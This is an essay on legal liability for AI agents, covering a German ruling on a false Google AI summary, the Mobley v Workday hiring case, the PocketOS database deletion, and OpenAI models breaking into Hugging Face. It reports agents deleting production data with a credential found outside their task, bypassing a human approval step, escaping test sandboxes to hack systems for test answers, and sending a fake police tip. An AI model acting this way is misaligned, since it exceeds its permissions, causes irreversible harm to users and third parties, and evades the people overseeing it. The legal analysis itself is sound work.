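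The claimants were two related publishers. When someone typed one publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the AI summary for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then listed typical features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publishers with other companies, although none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

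The court rejected Google's argument that a search engine only displays other people's information, and so is liable only if someone alerts it to an obvious violation. It found that the summary was Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google could have compared the summary with those sources. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. It said a false statement can do harm even if a diligent reader could disprove it, and compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article.

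The court also worried about a gap in protection. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites, because those websites had never made the false claims. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for less obvious ones.

The system's independence from its sources therefore counted against Google. If the system had only listed links, Google would have had the lighter responsibility of a search engine.

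The ruling is a preliminary injunction under German law on people who interfere with others' rights, which does not require fault. It orders Google to stop but does not award damages. The court did not decide whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained. Google announced that it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

The Munich court attributed the AI's output to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the service and its algorithms. If a newspaper put another company's AI summaries on its website, the newspaper would be offering the AI, but the developer would control the algorithms. *Moffatt* suggests that offering the AI is enough to make the newspaper responsible. The Munich court's emphasis on algorithms might also support a claim against the developer, but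 the court had no reason to consider that situation.

### A software company as the employers' legal agent

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used it. He says all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

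The main federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that Workday was such a legal agent, and also that it was an employment agency, which the laws cover separately.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. She also rejected the employment-agency theory, because Mobley had not sufficiently alleged that Workday finds candidates for employers.

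But she accepted the theory that Workday was a legal agent, because employers had allegedly handed it a task they traditionally performed themselves, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. On Mobley's account, Workday's software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but taking part in the decision.

Judge Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet program to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The employer would be discriminating, but the program's maker would not be its legal agent, because the employer had not "delegated responsibility" to the maker, a phrase the law firm Seyfarth quotes from the order. The employer chose the rule in that example, whereas Mobley alleges that Workday's software itself judges who is suitable.

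Workday argued that its software was only a tool, though a recruitment firm whose staff rejected the same applicants for the same employers would not be called one. Judge Lin replied that an artificial distinction between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

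The ruling is compatible with the Restatement's view of programs as instruments, because the legal agent is Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. The software is the instrument Workday allegedly uses to do its job. Commentary that describes the algorithm as the agent can obscure this. The judge ruled at an early stage, when courts have to assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Workday's software rejected anyone.

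### Can employers control software they cannot inspect?

A legal agent acts subject to the principal's control, which seems to be a problem for Mobley. The more the software decides for itself, the less the employers appear to control Workday. They cannot inspect the software's scoring rules or supervise it as it processes thousands of applications.

Chang answers that the Restatement requires a right of control, not its constant exercise. Under the Restatement, someone can also be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgement. A client usually can't direct the finer points of a lawyer's argument, but can give new instructions or end the relationship. Similarly, an employer can cancel its contract with Workday, switch off or reconfigure a feature, audit the results, or overrule a rejection.

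Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion", because the employer formally has control but the vendor makes the decisions. The term is new, and Judge Lin didn't use it, but the argument relies on ordinary agency law, which makes it more convincing.

Workday's public defence therefore helps it less than it seems to. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". This is a good defence if it means that a recruiter considers every applicant, because the employers have then delegated nothing. But if it only means that a recruiter could overrule the software, it describes the right of control that a principal has over a legal agent.

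Many products fall between these cases because they recommend applicants to a recruiter, who makes the final decision. Chang would make the vendor a legal agent if recruiters approve the recommendations almost automatically, but not if they weigh them alongside other factors. This is sensible, although it means that a vendor could be a legal agent at one company and only a supplier at another that uses the same software, depending on how each company's recruiters use the recommendations.

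Chang also excludes a company that publishes a model for anyone to download. An employer that runs that model on its own computers has not asked the publisher to act on its behalf. So this theory applies more easily to the company that sells a hiring service than to a separate company that trained the model inside it.

### Why the employers remain liable

The employers are absent from *Mobley* because Mobley did not sue them, not because the court released them. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, Judge Lin's reasoning was partly about stopping employers from avoiding liability by delegating hiring. Freeing the employer when delegation makes the vendor liable would defeat that aim.

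The agency theory also strengthens the case against the employers, since Workday can be their legal agent only if they are its principals. An applicant who proves that Workday rejected people on the employers' behalf has also proved much of the case against the employers.

Autonomy therefore lets applicants here sue the vendor as well as the employers. Someone who applied to a hundred companies can challenge the system in one case instead of bringing a hundred cases about software that no single employer understands. Workday and its customers can then settle who bears the cost. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers, which are promises to cover the other side's losses.

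The theory does not extend automatically to other kinds of harm, because it depends on statutes that make "any agent" of an employer liable. If an outside company had built Air Canada's chatbot, Moffatt could not have recovered damages from that company just by showing that it worked for the airline. Moffatt would have needed to show that the company owed passengers a duty of care and had breached it.

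Since October 2025, California's employment rules have used similar language, defining an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even if an automated system does all or part of the work. Chang seems to go too far in arguing that the regulators, Judge Lin and Mobley's lawyers arrived at this idea independently, and in treating their agreement as strong evidence for it. The regulators finalised the rules after Judge Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers could hardly ignore an order their case depends on. But because of the rules, the theory no longer rests on one judge's reading of federal law alone in California.

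### *Mobley* since 2024

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action, a group case that people must opt into. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the group to include applicants whose applications were processed using features from HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought the year before. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, but the judge defined the group by whether the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened applicants.

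Workday has also challenged the legal basis of the age claims. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to regulators' interpretations of unclear statutes. Workday argued in January 2026 that an earlier decision letting job applicants bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination had relied on such deference. The district court disagreed. Chang expects vendors to challenge the agency theory in the same way, since the federal employment regulator had supported Mobley but withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. He thinks this challenge should fail, because the theory is based on the word "agent" in the statute, and courts normally give an undefined legal term its common-law meaning.

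In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead. The claims were linked to California because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools at its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The developer's own work mattered more to that link than the employer's location.

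On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for further class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday argues that because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as a legal agent.

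This is Workday's strongest argument. If its status as an agent depends on how far recruiters relied on the software, as Chang's own test implies, that status could vary across thousands of jobs. The applicants could win the legal argument about agency and still have to prove agency separately for each employer.

Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unsuccessful applicants get rejection or silence everywhere. Showing whether the software made a difference would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants. The applicants' evidence has a gap too. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained from the company did not include it, and offered no opinion on causation.

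Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' legal agent or whether its software discriminated.

### Should courts use agency law for AI agents?

*Mobley* applies agency law to a company, but some scholars would go further and apply it to the AI agent itself. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that sufficiently sophisticated programs should be treated as legal agents of the people who use them. It contends that this would protect both users and third parties, because courts could draw on a large body of settled law.

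Treating an AI program as a legal agent would probably not benefit third parties. Moffatt recovered the money without the chatbot having that status, which might have let Air Canada argue that the chatbot had exceeded its authority. The idea has more appeal for users. If an AI agent is only an instrument, its user may have to honour a ridiculous purchase unless a doctrine such as mistake applies. Under apparent authority, the outcome would depend on whether the seller reasonably believed the user wanted the purchase, which seems a fair way to decide who should bear the loss. Courts could borrow this test without accepting that the program is a legal agent.

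Kolt uses agency law mainly to describe what can go wrong. A human legal agent may know things the principal doesn't, stretch vague instructions, serve someone else's interests, or pass the work on to others. An AI agent told to make $1 million raises the same problems, since its user has not said which platforms it may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may hire other agents. Employers manage people with incentives, monitoring and the threat of penalties, but Kolt doubts these will work on AI agents that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. He concludes that governing them will require new technical and legal infrastructure.

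Desai and Riedl object to applying agency law directly to software. They would instead use it to list the harms to avoid, then ask engineers how to avoid them. Part of their answer is the API, the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. The scholar Jonathan Zittrain has worried that an AI agent might order a thousand pizzas. A pizza company can prevent this by setting its system to refuse such an order, whatever led the agent to place it.

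This answers the pizza problem well but is less reassuring in other cases. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that typed, clicked and scrolled through ordinary websites much as a person would. The website's server can still refuse an order from such an agent, but because the agent needs no special interface, the server may not detect that software placed the order. In IMDA's example of the personal assistant that broke into a cloud storage company, the agent got around the barrier meant to stop it.

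Desai and Riedl are also more hopeful than Kolt about monitoring, noting that software may be easier to monitor than a human legal agent. Both views may be right, since a deployer can record every action its AI agent takes without understanding why the agent took it. The record may be enough for a court deciding who approved a payment, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether the same mistake will happen again.

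Kolt disagrees with Desai and Riedl less than it first appears. Kolt doesn't think agency law is sufficient, and Desai and Riedl use it to identify a problem that computer scientists have neglected. Human legal agents owe their principals loyalty and must avoid conflicts of interest. Desai and Riedl argue that developers should include these duties in alignment work, so that an AI agent serves its user's interests and doesn't only follow instructions.

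### Who is the principal when the developer's rules come first?

Loyalty is harder to define when an AI agent has instructions from several parties. Developers commonly build in rules that take priority over a deployer's instructions, and some publish the order of priority. If an airline's instructions to a chatbot conflict with the developer's rules, the chatbot is supposed to follow the developer's rules. One might conclude that the developer is the true principal.

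Strictly speaking, a program that cannot be a legal agent has no principal. Asking who its principal would be still matters, because the answer would help to show on whose behalf the system acted. Under the Restatement's definition, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The developer's priority is relevant mainly to control.

An accountant must refuse to falsify a client's books because professional rules outrank the client's instructions. The client is still the principal, and the professional body does not become one by setting those rules. Similarly, a developer's rule that a chatbot must not help with fraud limits what the airline can ask it to do, but the chatbot still answers passengers for the airline's benefit.

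The comparison fails if the developer's rule serves the developer's own business. Suppose the developer of an AI travel agent makes it prefer hotels that pay the developer a commission, even when the employer has asked for the cheapest suitable room. The agent is then working partly for the developer. A human travel adviser who secretly took such commissions would be disloyal to the client, who could usually claim the money. Similarly, under data protection law, a supplier that uses personal data for its own purposes becomes a controller.

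Even here, the deployer's responsibility to outsiders would probably not change. Apparent authority depends on what the principal leads the customer to believe, and customers cannot see the developer's rules. If Air Canada had instructed its chatbot never to promise refunds after travel, and a developer's rule about comforting grieving customers had overridden that instruction, Moffatt would still have seen the same answer on the same website. The airline could not have told him that the chatbot was speaking for someone else, though it might have had a better argument that it took reasonable care and a much better claim against the developer.

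## Vicarious liability: a deleted company database and the rogue employee

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live records those businesses work from. The agent was a coding assistant made by Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted about 30 hours later.

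The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. To do this, it used a token, a string of characters that works as a key, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete storage. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups PocketOS relied on disappeared too.

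The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had a record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, apparently all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane announcing the recovery on 27 April. So PocketOS and its customers lost several days of normal business and a lot of labour, but not the records.

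### What each company controlled

Four companies could have prevented the deletion:

- Anthropic trained the model, so it had the most control over how reliably the agent followed instructions and what it did when it met an obstacle.
- Cursor built the agent around that model and wrote its standing instructions. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails against actions that "could alter or destroy production environments".
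- Railway decided what a token could do and whether a deletion took effect at once.
- PocketOS chose to use the agent, added its own rules for the project, and kept the token where the agent could find it.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's account in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Someone who used Railway's website to delete a volume had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to deletion commands sent by software.

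Crane writes that every Railway token gives unlimited access. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS could have created a token limited to a single project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make this option obvious. A narrower token might not have helped. If PocketOS needed it to manage domains on the live site, the token would still have given access to the live database, unless Railway also let customers limit tokens to particular operations.

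Crane and Abdelwahab also give conflicting accounts of the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Since the data was recovered, a copy must have survived somewhere.

Tom's Hardware could find no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane treats this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more sceptical, partly because agents can be sycophantic. The logged command is better evidence of what happened than the agent's explanation.

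The rule that the agent quoted in its statement prohibits destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A person would understand the rule's purpose, but Cursor or PocketOS might have trouble proving that the rule clearly prohibited this deletion.

The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, puts much of the blame on PocketOS. It argues that Cursor's dangers were well known, and that the tool prompts a person to approve each action in an outside service unless the user has switched these prompts off. Crane's post does not mention whether PocketOS had switched them off.

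### The employee with a grudge

If a PocketOS engineer had deleted the database by mistake, holding the company responsible would seem normal. Law & Religion UK's *Vicarious liability* explains that before English courts impose vicarious liability, they look first at the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer, and then at the connection between that relationship and the wrong.

The UK Supreme Court decided *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) on the second question. Andrew Skelton worked on the supermarket chain's internal audit team. Hausfeld's *Morrisons data breach litigation* reports that he resented a minor disciplinary sanction for using work facilities to run his own mail-order business. In November 2013 Morrisons gave him the job of sending payroll data to its auditors. He also copied the data onto a personal USB stick and later published it online.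 The leak affected about 100,000 employees, and thousands of them sued Morrisons.

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held Morrisons liable, relying on an earlier case in which one of its petrol station attendants had assaulted a customer. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under the close-connection test, a court identifies the "field of activities" that the employer entrusted to the employee, then asks whether the wrongful act was so closely connected with those activities that the court can fairly regard it as done in the ordinary course of employment. According to UKSC Blog, publishing the data was not part of Skelton's field of activities. His job gave him the opportunity, but the Court required more than a causal link. It also mattered a great deal whether he was acting on Morrisons' business or for personal reasons, and he was taking revenge.

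The PocketOS agent had no such private purpose. It was trying to finish the job PocketOS had given it, and it chose a terrible method. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused a collision. The company was liable because he was doing his job, even though he did it in a forbidden way. The rules against destructive commands resemble the bus company's order. They may show that the employer took care, but that is no defence to vicarious liability.

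PocketOS could rely instead on *Beard v London General Omnibus* (1900), in which a conductor injured someone while turning a bus around. The company was not liable because driving was not the conductor's job. Similarly, PocketOS had assigned the agent to the staging environment, not to live storage. The argument is reasonable but would probably fail. PocketOS had let the agent run commands to fix technical problems, and by the agent's own account, it acted on the mistaken assumption that it was deleting something in staging. That looks more like a mistake in doing its assigned work than an act outside its role.

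An AI agent would resemble Skelton more closely if an outsider had hijacked it with hidden instructions, or if training had given it aims that conflicted with its user's. In most other cases the agent is pursuing the deployer's task, so the close-connection test would rarely help the deployer avoid liability.

### Could autonomy make an agent an independent contractor?

The deployer has a more interesting argument on the first question, about the relationship. A homeowner who hires a plumber is not normally liable if the plumber carelessly floods the house next door, because the plumber is an independent contractor and contractors are generally responsible for their own wrongs.

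Courts traditionally treated a worker as an employee if the hirer could control how the work was done, and as a contractor if the hirer could only specify the result, as when a homeowner tells a plumber what to fix. By that test, more autonomy makes an AI agent look more like a contractor. Of all the rules about human workers, this one comes closest to releasing a deployer from liability because the deployer gave up control.

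Arguing that they do not control how an agent works helps deployers less than it may seem, because English courts have largely stopped asking who controls the method. A hospital is liable for the surgeons it employs, even though its managers do not tell them where to cut. In a 2012 case about abuse at a Catholic school, Lord Phillips wrote that control now means the power to direct what an employee does, not how the employee does it.

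The Supreme Court decided *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* on the same day as *Morrison*. The case concerned a doctor accused of assaulting job applicants during medical examinations that the bank had arranged. The bank was not vicariously liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. He could refuse work, carried his own insurance and had other patients. An AI agent does not run its own business, even if it chooses its methods freely.

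American law gives more weight to control over how the work is done. Under the Restatement of Agency, a worker counts as an employee if the "manner and means" of the work are under the principal's control. The right to control is enough, as with Workday's customers, and PocketOS could have stopped the agent at any time or restricted what it could do.

The contractor rule also depends on the victim being able to sue somebody else. The neighbour with the flooded house can sue the plumber, who can buy insurance and take more care next time. If courts classed an AI agent as a contractor, they would release the deployer from vicarious liability, but the victim could not sue the agent, because it is software.

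A company could be the contractor, though. Suppose PocketOS had hired a database firm, and that firm's agent had deleted the records. PocketOS might then avoid vicarious liability because it had given the work to another business, not because the agent was autonomous. Cursor is harder to describe as a contractor, since it supplied a tool that PocketOS used for its own work.

Hiring a genuine contractor does not always release the hirer from liability either. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that the hirer can pay someone else to do the work but remains liable if they do it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty to her was non-delegable. Hospitals owe a similar duty to their patients, so a hospital could not escape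 liability by calling its scheduling agent a contractor. PocketOS is much less likely to owe such a duty to its business customers.

A hirer may also be liable if it commissions exceptionally dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin* (1934), a company was liable after photographers it had hired set fire to a cinema with the burning magnesium they used as a flash. Later courts have read this exception narrowly, and it is unlikely to cover a coding assistant, which is far less dangerous. IMDA's working group discussed a related rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a mine. Some members saw a useful analogy with an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others hesitated to call AI agents dangerous things.

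Finally, hirers are liable for their own carelessness in choosing, instructing or supervising a contractor. This limit matters most for AI agents because it covers the deployer's most important decisions: which agent to use, what access to give it, and when a person must approve its actions. A deployer may be negligent in giving an agent more freedom than the agent can safely handle.

American regulators also seem unlikely to accept autonomy as an excuse. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions and gave it authority.

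### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

The comparison with employees has a more basic problem. Vicarious liability requires a tort, or civil wrong, "committed by a third party", as the UK Supreme Court put it in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). Software has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort. On a strict reading, the deployer therefore cannot be vicariously liable for what the software does.

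Agency law's view of software as an instrument doesn't close this gap. It prevents a shop from disowning a sale made through its software, but a person who uses an instrument with proper care is not negligent if it unexpectedly fails. A careful deployer might therefore pay nothing for an AI agent's mistake, even though a careful employer would have to pay for the same mistake by a careless employee.

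An expert group advising the European Commission objected to this difference in 2019. It proposed that a business using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be as liable for the technology as it would be for the helper. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and its victims would be worse off for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

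The proposal needs a way to decide when software has done wrong, since vicarious liability normally depends on an employee's fault. The group suggested judging the technology by the standard for human helpers until it outperforms them, and after that by comparing it with similar technology on the market. PocketOS's agent would fail the human standard, because a competent engineer checks what a volume contains before deleting it. Medical diagnosis could be much harder to judge, especially if a system made fewer mistakes than doctors but different ones.

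The policy case for equal treatment is strong, but courts or legislators would have to change the law, because existing vicarious liability requires a person who did wrong. IMDA's working group left vicarious liability out of its list of existing legal mechanisms. It briefly considered whether agency or attribution rules could make a deployer responsible for an agent's acts, then prioritized contract and negligence.

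The gap is also narrower than it appears, because all these companies have human employees. If an engineer at PocketOS carelessly left a powerful token in a file, or one at Railway carelessly designed the deletion command, ordinary vicarious liability can make the employer answer for that engineer. The difficult cases are those in which everyone involved took reasonable care. Anthropic warned in 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

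### How the Singapore paper divides responsibility

IMDA published its discussion paper less than four weeks after the deletion, which the paper cites as an example of an agent causing harm despite safeguards. The paper covers private law and makes no policy recommendations. Most of the working group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, thought existing common law could deal with many cases. The group listed precautions that each company could reasonably take in the areas it controls.

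A model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful actions, and tell customers about remaining weaknesses, such as how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. The company that builds the agent could test the finished product and give people a way to approve its actions. A deployer could limit permissions, choose suitable tasks and check the agent regularly. Under this division of tasks, all three bear some responsibility in the PocketOS case.

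Railway's position is less obvious. Like the maker of the browser tool in the group's example of Alice's assistant, Railway had supplied something that worked properly, in this case a deletion command. But the group thought that what we expect of a company may depend on whether it knew that agents were using its systems or wanted them to. Railway did want them to, and Crane notes that the day before the deletion it had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

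Members disagreed about how much to expect from model developers. Some would expect developers to address only general risks, because no developer can anticipate everything people will do with a model. Others thought developers' control over the model called for stronger safeguards. The group added that, with the most advanced agents, control may shift further towards developers.

One member's real example shows why the deployer's precautions may not be enough. A company had followed the usual advice to require human approval. Its agent fixed a bug, but the head of engineering, who needed to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

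The group's method works better for identifying who could have acted than for deciding how much they should have done. Members could not say what level of safeguards is reasonable, and they accepted that an agent may cause harm even if every company takes care.

Strict liability would compensate victims in those cases. Some members worried that it would discourage testing, because companies that invest in testing would be treated the same as companies that don't. Others replied that even a careful company still released or used an agent that it knew to be unpredictable. The group discussed compromises, such as capping damages, making defendants prove that they were not at fault, covering only high-risk uses, or covering only consumers, which would exclude companies like PocketOS.

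### Who would bear the PocketOS loss?

PocketOS would struggle to recover its losses in negligence, because they are mostly financial. English courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant, and many American courts also restrict them. PocketOS could argue that deleting data is property damage, but the law on that is unsettled. Singapore's courts use the same test for a duty of care whatever the kind of loss, which might improve PocketOS's chances there.

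If a court did recognise a duty of care, Railway would be the easiest company to criticise. It already gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, so it knew how to prevent this kind of accident. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but PocketOS could point to the website's 48-hour delay, which was in place beforehand.

The case against Cursor would rest on its advertised guardrails and its record. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent ignored an instruction not to run anything. This helps PocketOS show that the harm was foreseeable, but it also supports The Daily WTF's point that PocketOS should have known better. Later deployers will find it even harder to plead ignorance, because in September 2026 another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over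 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'*.

Anthropic would probably be the hardest company to hold liable. PocketOS would have to show that a careless choice in training or testing caused the deletion, and separate its effect from those of Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own setup. Some of IMDA's members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside such a system. Crane criticises Cursor and Railway at length in the post but puts off discussing the model's share of responsibility.

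A court would probably reduce any award to reflect PocketOS's own mistakes. It left the token in a file and relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume.

Contract is a more natural route for PocketOS to recover its business losses, because it was a customer of both Railway and Cursor, but the result would depend on their terms. IMDA's working group expected companies with more bargaining power to disclaim liability for many incidents, or to warn that agents can behave unexpectedly. Laws on unfair terms limit such clauses, but they usually protect businesses less than consumers. PocketOS may have no contract with Anthropic covering this use, since it reached the model through Cursor. Strict product liability would not help either, because it generally excludes business losses. Unless the vendors' terms are unusually generous, PocketOS would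 probably bear most of its own loss.

The answer changes if the rental companies sue, because they have contracts with PocketOS, which promised them a working reservation system. Whether PocketOS broke that promise depends on the contract terms, particularly whether they guaranteed the service or only promised reasonable care. But PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent made the decision, because a business that uses someone else's product to perform a contract is still responsible for performing it. PocketOS would then have to recover its losses from Railway or Cursor, as far as their terms allowed.

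The rental companies could also try to sue Railway, Cursor or Anthropic directly. Without a contract, they would have to show that the company they sued owed them a duty of care. IMDA's working group doubted that even the company best placed to stop an agent has a close enough relationship with everyone the agent might harm to owe them all a duty. The travellers who could not collect their cars would normally have to claim against the rental companies.

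Treating the agent as PocketOS's employee would add little for the rental companies, which already have a contract to rely on. It would matter much more to a stranger physically injured by a careful deployer's agent.

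## Developers' own agents: the Hugging Face break-in and the laws it prompted

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It ran the test in an environment that was meant to be isolated, and relaxed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

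Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this. OpenAI was both their developer and their deployer, so their autonomy can't shift responsibility from one company to another in this case. It could only leave nobody liable.

### What the companies disclosed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material hosted by Hugging Face into a public dataset. They also got into a few accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

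Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. It has since locked away the research model that did most of the damage, which it had never planned to release, and delayed some training runs.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic found several of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. Its staff had told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the test environments were connected.

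More disclosures followed. By 2 October, Johnson (2026) was calling such incidents "seemingly routine" in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and naming Meta and Google among the companies whose models had been involved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that a disclosure a week later concerned a fake tip Anthropic's models had sent to the police during testing.

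### A hacking law that requires intent

Prosecutors can bring charges and victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident would make them read like an indictment that included a confession. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the one thing missing from the real case, a person who meant to break in.

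If an employee had carried out the break-in, OpenAI could also have been guilty, because American companies can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that this liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and that an AI system has no intent in the criminal-law sense. Vicarious liability also requires a human wrongdoer, so it has the same limitation.

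The agents' written reasoning doesn't by itself show what anyone at OpenAI knew or intended. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. That statement would be strong evidence against an engineer who had written it in an email, but from a model it is at best evidence of what the model was going to do. It would help to convict someone at OpenAI only if that person had read it and let the attack continue.

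Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be considering a charge under the statute as it stands.

Some lawyers think the statute might apply anyway. Cohen and her co-authors point to a provision on recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. They argue that a company may have been reckless if it disabled a model's safeguards, told the model to look for weaknesses, and left it some connection to the outside world.

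That is a plausible description of recklessness, but the provision, as Cohen and colleagues quote it, also requires that the defendant "intentionally" accessed the computer before "recklessly" causing damage. The theory therefore works only if someone meant to get into Hugging Face's systems.

Their precedents have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a self-replicating program that spread across university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. The court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, even if not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche deliberately sent out a software update that allegedly harmed customers' cars, though it may not have wanted the harm.

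Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, gave Johnson a different argument. He said that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its models might behave this way, and that after several incidents any new one is at least "knowing". This is a good argument that companies now know the risk, but knowing that something may happen is different from doing it intentionally. A large delivery company, for example, knows that its vans will probably injure somebody this year, but it doesn't intentionally run anyone over.

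A company could also be guilty through wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, suggests that this doctrine could apply to organisations that use highly capable agents and deliberately avoid asking how they get their results.

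OpenAI's account doesn't fit this very well. One of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't appreciate what that meant. This looks like bad internal communication. It would be different if executives had decided not to monitor the tests because they were afraid of what they might learn.

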